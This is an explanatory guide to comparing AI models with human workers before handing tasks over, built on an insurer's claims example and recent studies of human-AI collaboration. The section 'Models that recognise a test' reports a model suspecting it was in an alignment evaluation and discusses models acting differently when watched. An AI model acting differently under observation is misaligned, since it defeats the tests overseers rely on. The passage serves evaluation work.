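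Next, the insurer draws a random sample from all the claims it has recently received, including routine ones. Makers of published tests often choose their tasks differently. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?* describes APEX-Agents, a test of work in banking, consulting and law. Professionals wrote its tasks from scratch, then revised them to be harder, partly with the help of language models. Epoch AI finds it unclear how much this made the tasks differ from actual work. A hard test is useful for ranking models, but the insurer can't use it to determine how often a model would err on ordinary claims.

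The model must not have seen the claims in training either. Margondai and colleagues cite evidence of this problem in SWE-bench, a test in which models fix software bugs. Given only a bug's description, models could name the faulty file far more often for software in the test than for other software, which suggests they had memorised some of the test's software.

The sample also has to be large enough. Because both parties judge the same claims, only the claims on which exactly one of them is right affect the comparison. If the model alone is right on b claims out of n and the person alone on c, then:

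model's lead = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, only the model was right on 100 and only the person was right on 50. The model's lead is 5 percentage points with a standard error of 1.2, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.6 to 7.4 points. With 100 cases in the same proportions, the interval would run from −2.5 to 12.5 points, and the insurer couldn't tell which was better.

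### Whom the model has to beat

Human performance on a task depends heavily on who is counted and how. *H-ARC* (2024) measured people on ARC, an earlier set of puzzles similar to ARC-AGI-2. On the evaluation puzzles, participants were right 47.8% of the time on the first try and 64.2% within three tries. But for 98.8% of the puzzles, at least one participant found the answer within three tries. A model that solved 80% would do much better than the average participant but still miss many puzzles that someone in the group had solved.

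The time limit can even change whether humans or AI score higher. Margondai and colleagues cite a comparison on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. With two hours per task, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts, but with 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. A study that allowed only two hours would have missed the experts' lead, though the figures come from a 2025 report and that lead may have disappeared since.

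The tools people can use also affect the comparison, so physicians without a search engine were a poor baseline for a hospital. A comparison of legal research by the company Vals AI was fairer in this respect, because the lawyers could use digital search tools. According to Kahn (2025), in *The problem with ‘human in the loop’ AI?*, the lawyers' median score was 69%, compared with 74% for ChatGPT and 76 to 78% for three specialised legal systems. Critics objected that the test left out several of the most widely used legal systems. This matters to a firm deciding which system to buy, but much less to one asking whether any available system can match its lawyers. A bigger limitation is that the score combined accuracy with authoritativeness and appropriateness. ChatGPT was the most accurate system on many types of question but lost points on the other two criteria, so a firm that mainly fears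 false statements of law would need the separate scores.

People also make slips. The experts who scored 65% on the science questions in GPQA would have scored 74% without the errors they later recognised. A study of what experts know should exclude such errors, but the insurer should count them when it measures its handlers' accuracy, because the handlers will go on making them at work.

*An Objective Laboratory Protocol for Evaluating Cognition of Non-Human Systems* (2021), which proposes a general method for comparing machines with people, warns against drawing the human sample too broadly or too narrowly and settles on adults who share a first language. The choice is easier for an organisation, which should compare the model with the people who would otherwise make the decision, working with their usual tools and time. For the insurer, these are handlers on the normal rota who spend 12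 minutes on a claim, rather than the head of the fraud department with more time. Where it can, the insurer should use decisions that handlers made before they knew about the study, since people who know they are competing with a machine may take more care than usual.

The insurer must also decide whether to compare the model with one handler or several. If three handlers were each right on 80% of claims and made mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right on 89.6%. Colleagues tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller, and a panel costs three times as much. The insurer should compare the model with a panel only on claims that a panel would actually decide. It should likewise test the model with the version, instructions and number of tries that it would have in use.

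### Correct answers from an independent source

To find out which claims were fraudulent, the insurer can have investigators contact the airline, the shops and the hotel without knowing what the handler or the model decided. This is expensive, so the insurer may be tempted to ask its senior handlers for the correct answers instead.

Suppose the senior handlers are right on 90 claims in 100. The model is right on 95, and its mistakes are unrelated to theirs. An ordinary handler is right on 85 but learned the job from the senior handlers and repeats 7 of their 10 mistakes.

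| | Claims actually judged correctly | Claims on which the verdict matches the senior handlers' |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 95 | 86 |
| Ordinary handler | 85 | 89 |

The handler gets credit for the seven shared mistakes, and the model loses credit for every claim that it gets right and the senior handlers get wrong. The study would therefore find the handler three points better, although the model is actually ten points better.

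For their eye photographs, Raghu and colleagues used the verdict that doctors reached after discussion. This is better than one doctor's opinion because discussion removes many individual mistakes, but it can't reveal a mistake that the whole profession makes. A later biopsy or the course of the disease can sometimes reveal such a mistake.

For some functions, such as judging the quality of a report, expert opinion is the only standard, so the insurer would need to check how far the experts agree. The 2021 protocol recommends having a sample of graders score the same human answers, and treats widely scattered scores as a sign that a question depends too much on personal bias or cultural background. Margondai and colleagues describe GDPval, an OpenAI test of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, in which experienced professionals compared work by people and models without knowing which was which.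 The graders rated the best 2025 model's work as good as or better than the experts' in just under half of the tasks, but agreement between graders was limited, so a small lead on such a test may depend on who did the grading.

Using a model as the grader is cheaper but creates the same problem as using the senior handlers. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work, so a model should not grade comparisons that include its own output.

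Well-known tests also have errors in their answer keys. Margondai and colleagues cite an estimate that 6.5% of the answers are wrong in MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions. When two parties both score above about 90%, such errors can determine which one scores higher.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

The insurer already has ten years of records showing which claims were fraudulent, and testing the model on them would cost little. But the records show fraud only where a handler ordered an investigation. If a handler paid a fraudulent claim without investigating it, the records list it as honest. If the model flags that claim, the test counts a correct decision as a false alarm. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because past deciders determined which cases have a known outcome.

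Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues faced this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges there decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and under state law they are supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict that risk. They could check its predictions for released defendants, but nobody can know whether a jailed defendant would have appeared. Assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records could make the algorithm look better than it is, because the judge may have jailed someone for a good reason that isn't in the records.

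Their solution used the fact that some judges are more lenient than others, while defendants are assigned to them more or less at random. Suppose lenient judges release 90 defendants in 100 and strict judges release 80. The two groups of defendants are alike on average. From the 90 whom the lenient judges released, the algorithm picks the ten riskiest to jail. That leaves 80, the same number that the strict judges released. Both groups of 80 were actually released, so their outcomes are known. If fewer of the algorithm's 80 failed to appear, it chose better than the strict judges did.

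The algorithm did better than the stricter judges in this test. In a broader simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that it could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. They measured crime mainly as failure to appear. These estimates are less certain than the comparison between judges because they require assumptions about how jailed defendants would have behaved. However, that comparison can only test an algorithm that jails more people than the lenient judges do, not one that releases people whom every judge would jail.

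Unlike a court, the insurer can simply investigate a random sample of the claims that handlers would have paid without question. At $150 each, 300 investigations would cost $45,000 and show how much fraud both the handlers and the model miss.

### Harm and kinds of case

Suppose the insurer now has 1,000 claims with reliable answers, and it separates the 50 with handwritten receipts from the 950 with printed ones. A missed fraud costs it $1,500 on average, and a needless investigation costs $200, including the annoyance to an honest customer.

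| | Claims | Model's errors | Handlers' errors | Harm from model's errors | Harm from handlers' errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed receipts | 950 | 6 missed frauds, 30 needless investigations | 14 missed frauds, 86 needless investigations | $15,000 | $38,200 |
| Handwritten receipts | 50 | 12 missed frauds, 8 needless investigations | 1 missed fraud, 4 needless investigations | $19,600 | $2,300 |
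| All claims | 1,000 | 56 | 105 | $34,600 | $40,500 |

The model makes about half as many errors as the handlers, but its errors do nearly as much harm in total. More than half of that harm comes from a twentieth of the claims. If the model took the claims with printed receipts and the handlers kept the rest, the total harm would fall to $17,300, half of what it would be if the model took every claim. If the insurer had seen only the average accuracies, 94.4% for the model and 89.5% for the handlers, it would have given the model every claim.

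Fifty claims is a small sample, but a gap of 15 errors in 50 is too wide to put down to chance. Smaller gaps are more likely to be due to chance, particularly if the insurer looks for them after seeing the results. If it compares the two parties on 20 unrelated kinds of claim where they are equally good, using the usual 5% significance threshold, the chance of finding at least one false difference is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). The insurer should therefore name the kinds it cares about before the study and check any unexpected difference on new claims. It must also be able to recognise each kind in advance, which rules out "claims from dishonest customers".

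### Disasters too rare to appear in a sample

Some errors are so harmful that the insurer has to worry about them even if the study finds none. Suppose that approving the first claim from an organised gang costs $500,000 because hundreds of similar claims follow, and that the model never makes this mistake in 300 claims.

If the true rate of an error is p, the chance of seeing none in n unrelated cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

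(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 claims without this mistake, the insurer can conclude only that the rate is below about 1%. At 1%, the expected loss from this mistake alone would be $5,000 per claim, which is more than most luggage is worth. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the insurer would need about 30,000 claims without this mistake.

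Even this bound assumes that the claims are unrelated and that future claims will resemble them. Three hundred claims from passengers on one delayed flight are closer to a single test repeated many times. The handlers' record has the same limits, so if they haven't approved a gang's claim in 300 cases either, the study can't show which of the two is safer.

Instead of waiting for more ordinary claims, which would settle this slowly, the insurer can write claims that imitate known gangs and measure how often each party is fooled. This test doesn't measure how often such claims arrive. The insurer can also limit the damage, for example by holding payment whenever several new claims share a bank account. If that reduces the cost of the mistake from $500,000 to $5,000, then 300 clean claims put an upper bound of about $50 per claim on the expected loss.

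### Test scores and performance at work

The insurer might hope to skip all this and rely on published results. Three evaluations from November 2026 show why that would be risky.

On the easy questions from Kelly and colleagues, the five best models were right at least once in every family of four related questions, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right every time. Their single-try scores were 96 to 98%. If the model decides each claim once, the single-try score is the relevant one. But if a claim has ten receipts and the model must read all of them correctly, 97% accuracy per receipt gives only a 74% chance of a claim without errors (0.97¹⁰), assuming the mistakes are unrelated.

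Kelly and colleagues kept only questions on which at least one model in a panel of five had failed during development, so their results overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general. The gap between the best-case and the consistent score ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points across the 18 models, so an insurer that tests a leading model and then installs a cheaper one has learned very little about the model it will use.

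Hong's evaluation for Epoch AI gives more direct evidence that test scores can mislead. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. On tasks from Epoch's own work, graded by hand, Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%. An employer choosing by the index would have expected them to do equally well. The exact gap is uncertain because such evaluations are small. The previous round had 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

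Meeting 65% of the requirements also doesn't mean that the model succeeded on 65 tasks in 100. Hong and colleagues noted that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work from the October round if an employee had submitted it. The Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects such as architectural drawings and animations, gives no partial credit. Human evaluators judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 met this standard on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the test first appeared. The two tests cover different work, so their scores aren't comparable, but an organisation thinking of removing human review needs the stricter kind of test, which counts only work that is acceptable as a whole.

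OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is based on tasks that the company's researchers gave to its agents. In October, the agents completed without help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success varied by type of work, from 25% for writing the code that serves models to users to 79% for monitoring training runs. These figures come from real work, which is a great advantage over a test. But the researchers chose what to hand over and presumably avoided tasks they expected to fail, so the agents might do worse on the full range. The figures also don't show how often a person would have succeeded on the same tasks, so they don't establish whether the agents are more reliable than people.

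Another common measure is the length of task that a model can complete, usually with a 50% success rate. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that tasks must be about a quarter as long for a model to succeed 80% of the time. A model that completes half of its eight-hour tasks might therefore complete 80% of tasks that take about two hours, and it might be reliable enough to work without supervision only on much shorter ones.

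Tests are often faulty. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch's latest reviews verified one benchmark and found three flawed, while four others came with too little information to judge. Measurement is also becoming harder as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude this about the skills used in AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

### Models that recognise a test

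A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which is a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This does not prove that the model changed its behaviour, but if the suspicion had made it behave better, the test would have missed the problem it was meant to find.

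A model may behave differently in a test if its input suggests that it is being watched. This is less of a concern for luggage claims, which look much the same in a test as at work, and a model is unlikely to read a receipt differently. It is more of a concern for functions that involve permission or restraint, such as deciding whether to stop before deleting a customer's files, because a good test result may not show how the model acts when it is unobserved.

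The insurer can reduce the problem with a shadow trial. For two months, the model receives every new claim in the same format and at the same time as it would after a handover, but its verdict has no effect and the handlers don't see it. If nothing in the input differs, the model can't distinguish the trial from real use. The trial also shows how the model handles claims with unreadable scans or missing pages, which someone might have removed from a test set. A shadow trial works less well for an agent that has to act, because the agent may detect that its actions have no consequences.

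### Measuring after a handover

If the insurer gives the model the claims with printed receipts, that decision will rest on a study of one version of the model, one group of handlers and one period's claims, and all three will change.

The vendor may replace the model, and a new version that is more accurate on average can still be worse at a particular kind of claim. The insurer should keep a set of claims with known answers that it never shares with the vendor, and run every new version on them before switching. This test can catch a worse model, but it can miss mistakes caused by changes in the claims. If an airline redesigns its baggage receipts, the old claims won't contain the new design, so the model may pass the test while making mistakes on current claims every day.

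Some people will change their claims to make the model fail. A random sample measures how often the model errs on the claims it receives, but a fraudster looks for claims it gets wrong. If the model approves a particular forged receipt 3% of the time and the attempts are independent, someone who submits it ten times under different names has a 26% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.97¹⁰). A trick that works reliably does more damage, because it might have fooled only a few of 40 handlers but will fool a single model on every claim until somebody notices. An error affecting one claim in 1,000 during the study could affect one in ten a month after the trick appears online.

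The insurer therefore needs to keep checking randomly selected claims. If it investigates only the claims that the model flags, it will never find the frauds that the model approves. This is the selective labels problem again, now caused by the model's decisions instead of the handlers'. Customer complaints don't help much either, since people who are paid for false claims have no reason to complain.

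The size of a random audit depends on how precise the answer has to be. For an expected error rate r and a margin of error d, the number of cases needed at 95% confidence is approximately:

n = 1.96² × r × (1 − r) / d²

If the insurer expects an error rate of 5% and wants to know it to within 2 percentage points, it needs to audit about 456 claims (3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0004). If the model decides 15,000 claims a quarter, the audit covers about 3% of them and costs about $68,000 at $150 per investigation. A margin of 1 point would take four times as many claims. The insurer can spread the audit evenly over the quarter, so that a sudden change shows up before the quarter ends. If one in twenty claims comes from a country it has just begun to serve, only about 23 of the 456 will be from there, so it should draw a separate sample of those.

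The audit measures the model's errors but not the handlers'. After a handover, the handlers no longer decide these claims, so the insurer can't compare their current error rate with the model's. To keep the comparison, the insurer can also send some of the audited claims to a handler, who decides without seeing the model's verdict. Suppose the audit finds that the model's error rate has risen from 5% to 8%, and the insurer considers returning the work to the handlers. Doing so would lead to more errors if the handlers' error rate on the same claims has risen from 10% to 14%, perhaps because forgeries have improved or the handlers are out of practice.

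Handlers also have to make these parallel decisions as they normally would. They may rush if they know their verdict won't count, or take unusual care if they know they are being compared with the AI. The insurer can avoid this by letting the handler's verdict stand on those claims, so that the handler is deciding an ordinary case.

The functions that stay with people also need to be measured again. In its first study, the insurer left handwritten receipts with the handlers because the model missed 12 frauds in 50 claims. A later model may miss fewer. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* recommends choosing tasks that people regularly do at work and repeating the test as models improve. When one of Epoch's researchers first ran such a test, AI failed every task. By October 2026, Epoch had partly automated the production of its basic charts.

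## When a person decides with AI advice

The insurer's study measures the model and the handlers separately. It can't show how accurate the handlers would be if they saw the model's verdict before deciding, because that also depends on which verdicts they accept. An experiment on AI advice has to measure people alone, the AI alone and people with the AI's advice, all on the same task.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 370 results from 106 experiments of this kind, published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the results are mostly about AI advice.

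The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy on images or errors in estimates. To compare them, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a slight correction for small samples. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.64 means a gain of 6.4 points.

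| People with AI, compared with | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The better of the two, in deciding tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
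| The better of the two, in creating tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

The AI's advice helped people, but on average whichever was stronger, the person or the AI, would have done better alone. The outcome depended heavily on which was stronger. One of the experiments tested two tasks with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time on both. People alone correctly classified about 55% of hotel reviews as real or fake, and the AI's advice raised this to 69%, still below the AI's own score. On pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with advice, which was better than either the people or the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong.

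A deciding task asks people to choose from a fixed set of options, such as whether a claim is fraudulent. A creating task asks for open-ended work, such as a letter explaining why a claim was refused. Only 34 of the results came from creating tasks, so the gain in those tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues attribute the difference to creating tasks having some parts that suit people and others that suit AI. A person can decide what the letter should argue and leave the standard paragraphs to the AI. But in most of the deciding tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then had to choose between the two answers.

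The results varied far more than chance would explain, and they come from older AI and from tasks that researchers chose. Newer models outperform people on more tasks. Unless people have also become better at using AI, this moves tasks from the group where combinations gained to the group where they lost.

### Learning when to trust the AI

The average may also be disappointing because participants had little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the right answer after each case. Only 10 of the 74 papers included such feedback in any condition. Without feedback, a person can't discover, for example, that the AI is excellent on printed receipts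 but poor on handwritten ones.

Berger and colleagues then compared the results with and without feedback, again measuring people with AI against whichever of the two did better alone. The average g was −0.17 without feedback and 0.12 with it. The difference was larger when the AI explained its output, with an average g of −0.31 without feedback (148 results) and 0.30 with it (24 results). Explanations had made no significant difference in the original meta-analysis, perhaps because it combined these two groups. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, but people who later see the right answer can learn which explanations to distrust.

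Berger and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is suggestive. None of the experiments varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so the ones that gave feedback may have differed in other ways. The estimate of 0.30 is also uncertain, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.48. In three studies with records of individual decisions, participants learned to side with a better AI only when the task gave them useful signals. Learning to follow a better AI can at most bring people up to its level. To do better, they also have to learn where it goes wrong.

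Feedback is harder to provide at work than in a laboratory. If a claims handler accepts the model's advice to pay a fraudulent claim, she will probably never learn that it was a mistake. The random investigations the insurer uses to audit its model could therefore also train its handlers, if the handlers see the results.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Professionals can also fail to benefit from good AI advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), radiologists assessed cases with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without contextual information that the AI didn't have. The contextual information improved their performance, but the AI's predictions did not, on average.

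Agarwal and colleagues traced this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of their own information, a mistake called correlation neglect. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can overcome these mistakes, the best arrangement gives each case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with AI advice. An August 2026 version of the paper keeps this conclusion.

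Correlation neglect can have a large effect on a single diagnosis. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives the example of a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. The doctor and the AI each detect 70% of the patients who have it and wrongly flag 1% of those who don't. If only one of them has assessed the patient and raised a flag, the chance of disease is 6.5%, because healthy patients are much more common. If both raise a flag and their evidence is independent, the chance is 83%.

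Now suppose that the AI flagged the X-ray only because of the same shadow the doctor saw. Its flag then adds no information, and the chance of disease is still 6.5%. A doctor who counts the flag as independent evidence will believe the chance is 83% and may treat a healthy patient. She would have made a better decision without the AI, even though it is as accurate as she is.

The paper expresses the effect of advice as a difference between two quantities:

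gain from advice = value of the AI's information to this person − loss from misusing it

The value of AI advice is the reduction in expected loss that a perfect user would get by adding the AI's output to what the person already knows. This value can be close to zero even for a very accurate AI if the person already has the same information. The loss from misuse is how far the person's actual decisions fall short of the perfect user's. If this loss is larger than the value, the advice makes the person's decisions worse.

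AI advice can be made more useful in two ways. Developers can train the AI to predict what people miss, which makes its information more valuable. People can also be taught to recognise when the AI is relying on evidence they have already considered, which reduces misuse of the advice. A comparison of accuracy would not distinguish between these two improvements.

### Low, middle and high overlap

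To find out when each arrangement is best, the paper treats information as a collection of equally useful clues. Suppose an appraiser and a model each estimate the price of a house. Both know the floor area and recent sales nearby. The appraiser has also noticed damp in the cellar, and the model has analysed sales across the country. The overlap, λ, is the share of the model's clues that the appraiser already has.

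Let h be the number of clues the appraiser has and a the number the model has. Let k be the value, also in clues, of what anyone would know about house prices before looking at this house. With T = k + h + a, the expected squared errors are proportional to:

- appraiser alone: 1 / (k + h)
- model alone: 1 / (k + a)
- appraiser with advice: 1 / T + 2λa / T²

The last formula applies when the appraiser knows how accurate each estimate is but treats the two as independent. The term 2λa / T² is the penalty for overlap. This penalty reflects both the smaller amount of new information and the double counting of what the estimates share.

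Suppose k, h and a are all 20, so the appraiser and the model are equally accurate. If the model shares 25% of its clues with the appraiser, its advice reduces her expected squared error by 22%. If it shares 80%, the advice increases that error by 2%, although the model is just as accurate as before.

If k and h stay at 20 and the model improves, the best arrangement changes as follows.

| Overlap | Appraiser alone is best | Appraiser with advice is best | Model alone is best |
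|---|---|---|---|
| Low (25%) | Never | With up to 51 clues in the model | With 52 or more |
| Middle (60%) | With up to 8 | With 9 to 24 | With 25 or more |
| High (80%) | With up to 20 | Never | With more than 20 |

With low overlap (below 50%), even a weak model helps because most of what it contributes is new. With middle overlap (50% to 75% in this example), a weak model does harm because its few new clues don't make up for the double counting, and advice is the best arrangement only for models of intermediate strength. With high overlap (75% and above), the appraiser with advice always does worse than one of the two alone, so the best arrangement switches directly from the appraiser to the model as the model gets stronger. The general formula for the boundary between middle and high overlap is ½ + h / (2(k + h)).

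In all three rows, the model alone is eventually best, assuming people do not learn to use AI better. An appraiser who recognised the shared clues could always extract any new information from the model and add her own observation of the damp, so the model alone would never be the best choice, however strong it became. According to the paper, automation is unavoidable only if AI improves while people's use of it stays the same. The thresholds therefore apply to a particular group of people at a particular time.

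The theory also assumes that overlap stays constant as AI improves. That is reasonable if a new model extracts more from the same kind of records, but not if it is also given camera images that show the damp. And the theory leaves out the radiologists' other mistake, which was to give the AI too little weight. A person who largely ignores a much better model will do worse than that model even without double counting.

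Even a person who reasons perfectly may be unable to benefit from an AI's advice if she doesn't know how good the AI is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, looked for ways of using the AI's estimate that would improve on the person's own at every level of AI quality she considers possible. If the person's and the AI's errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, such a method exists as long as the AI's estimates are at least somewhat informative. If their errors tend to go in the same direction, it exists only if the AI is good enough, and the person's own estimate poor enough, to outweigh the correlation. In data from forecasting and social science, people and language models tended to err in the same direction. Telling the models to focus on what others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it.

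### Physicians and law students with AI

Much of the research on whether people accept the right advice provides little evidence about professionals. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured this, and 20 of them tested novices.

The best-known trial with professionals is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024). Fifty physicians worked through difficult written cases with their usual reference sources, and some also had GPT-4. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%. The trial didn't test why physicians gained so little from a model that did so well by itself.

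*A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* used chat logs from two trials to examine whether the shortfall arose because physicians described the cases badly to the chatbot. Some physicians pasted in the whole case, while others pasted parts of it, wrote a summary or typed short queries as they would into a search engine. None of these approaches led to higher scores than the others. The shortfall may therefore have more to do with how physicians used the answers, although the study doesn't rule out other differences in their prompts as a cause.

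*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, a 2026 trial by Chanda, Wies and colleagues, tested 46 physicians working in dermatology on 16 multiple-choice questions each. After each answer, the physician saw the AI's choice and up to five passages it had cited from guidelines and a textbook, judged whether the passages supported the choice, and could then change the answer. The physicians were right 70.8% of the time alone and 82.6% with the AI. Thirty-seven improved and one got worse.

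Chanda and colleagues note that the physicians were no more accurate than the AI itself. Readers can reconstruct the comparison for all 736 decisions from the counts in the paper.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Physician right before advice** | 473 | 48 |
| **Physician wrong before advice** | 171 | 44 |

The AI alone was right 644 times (87.5%), and the physicians with its advice were right 608 times. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 692 times (94.0%). The physicians gave the right answer in 31 cases where the AI was wrong, but a wrong answer in 67 cases where the AI was right. In 61 of those 67 cases, they had started with a wrong answer and didn't switch to the AI's.

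The cited passages helped physicians when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong. When a physician was wrong and the AI right, the physician switched to the right answer 77% of the time if a passage seemed to support it, and 34% if none did. When the physician was right and the AI wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no passage seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if one did, though these samples are small. The physicians also never learned whether the AI had been right, and Berger and colleagues found that explanations were associated with poor results when people got no such feedback.

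The trial has other limits. No group reconsidered its answers without the AI, so part of the improvement may have come from taking a second look. The AI ran on Llama-4 Scout, an openly available model that a clinic could run on its own computers. The same system running on GPT-5 answered 93.0% of a larger set of questions correctly, and physicians would have had fewer errors to correct with an AI that accurate.

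Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a larger improvement in a randomised trial on rare diseases, reported in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*. They gave 76 physicians five cases each. Those with only internet search diagnosed 28.0% correctly, and those who also had the AI diagnosed 49.4%, in about the same time. However, physicians with the AI were highly confident in 66% of their wrong diagnoses, compared with 27% in the other group. Chen and colleagues reported no score for the AI alone on these cases, so the trial doesn't show whether physicians using the AI did better than the AI would have done alone.

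Research on legal work has the same gap. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, a trial led by Daniel Schwarcz and Sam Manning, 127 law students completed six realistic assignments without AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, a tool that bases its answers on legal sources. According to LawSites' *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025), o1-preview raised work quality by about 10 to 28% on four of the assignments, and Vincent AI raised it by 8 to 15%. The reported results don't include either tool working alone. The Vals AI comparison of legal research tested lawyers and AI separately but not together.

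Written cases also favour the AI in these comparisons because it can read everything the physician reads, which leaves the physician little to add. In a clinic, a physician can examine the patient, ask another question or remember the last visit. Radiologists benefited from contextual information, which suggests that such information matters. A hospital therefore shouldn't conclude from a test on written cases that its physicians would add nothing at the bedside.

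### When a veto adds accuracy

A person who decides with AI advice can veto the AI's answers. For yes-or-no questions, if the person never changes an answer on which both agree, the arithmetic is the same as for a router. Each correct veto gains a right answer and each mistaken one loses one, so vetoes raise accuracy if more than half of them are correct. Accepting wrong advice misses a chance to improve on the AI, but it doesn't lower accuracy below that of the AI alone, because the AI would have made the same mistake by itself.

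Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, proved a more general version. If the person never changes a shared answer, complementarity requires that the person be right more often than wrong when overriding the AI, and that the AI be right more often than wrong when the person gives way. If the AI is the more accurate of the two, the first condition is enough, because it implies the second.

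They applied this to seven sets of clinical data in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the output of a real or simulated AI, and made a final decision. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

| Task | Clinician alone | AI alone | Clinician with advice | Vetoes that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
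| Bleeding risk in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |

In the last three tasks, clinicians working alone were already slightly more accurate than the AI, and clinicians with AI advice were more accurate than either alone. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and letting them overrule it lowered accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern across much more varied experiments.

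In the four failed tasks studied by Campagner and colleagues, clinicians overrode the AI too often, and mostly when it was right. They kept their own answer in 68 to 87% of disagreements, compared with 47 to 73% in the three successful tasks. Campagner and colleagues instead describe the failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

This mistake is likely because a more accurate AI is right in most cases where exactly one side is right. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, random vetoes would be wrong two times in three. Choosing vetoes well improves these odds, but perhaps not enough. In the dermatology trial, physicians were right before advice in 22% of the cases where exactly one side was right. When they then stayed with their own side in such cases, they were right 34% of the time. They could tell to some extent when to trust themselves,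 but they would have needed to be right more than half the time to do better than by always following the AI.

A veto that lowers accuracy can still reduce harm. In the dermatology trial, the physicians prevented 31 errors and introduced 67, so the veto would have reduced harm if the prevented errors were on average more than 2.2 times as harmful as the introduced ones. The insurer could let handlers overrule the model only when it recommends paying a suspicious claim, since a missed fraud costs much more than a needless investigation.

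A veto is most likely to help when the person has information that the model lacks. For example, a handler who has spoken to the customer may know that the suitcase turned up yesterday. If the handler has only the same form and receipts as a more accurate model, a feeling that the model is wrong is a weaker reason to overrule it. The insurer could ask handlers to record any information they used that the model lacked, and then check whether vetoes based on that information are correct more often than other vetoes.

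If investigators check 40 vetoes and find 24 correct, the success rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45 to 75%. The insurer can't yet tell whether the veto improves or reduces accuracy. With 200 vetoes and the same success rate, the interval would run from about 53 to 67%, which would be enough to justify keeping the veto for that kind of claim.

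## Sending each case to the person or the model

A handler who can veto the model's verdict has to look at every claim, including the many that the model gets right. A router saves most of that time by sending her only some of the claims to decide. This improves accuracy only if she judges those claims better than the model would. Routers usually choose which claims to send her based on the model's confidence.

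### Building a confidence router

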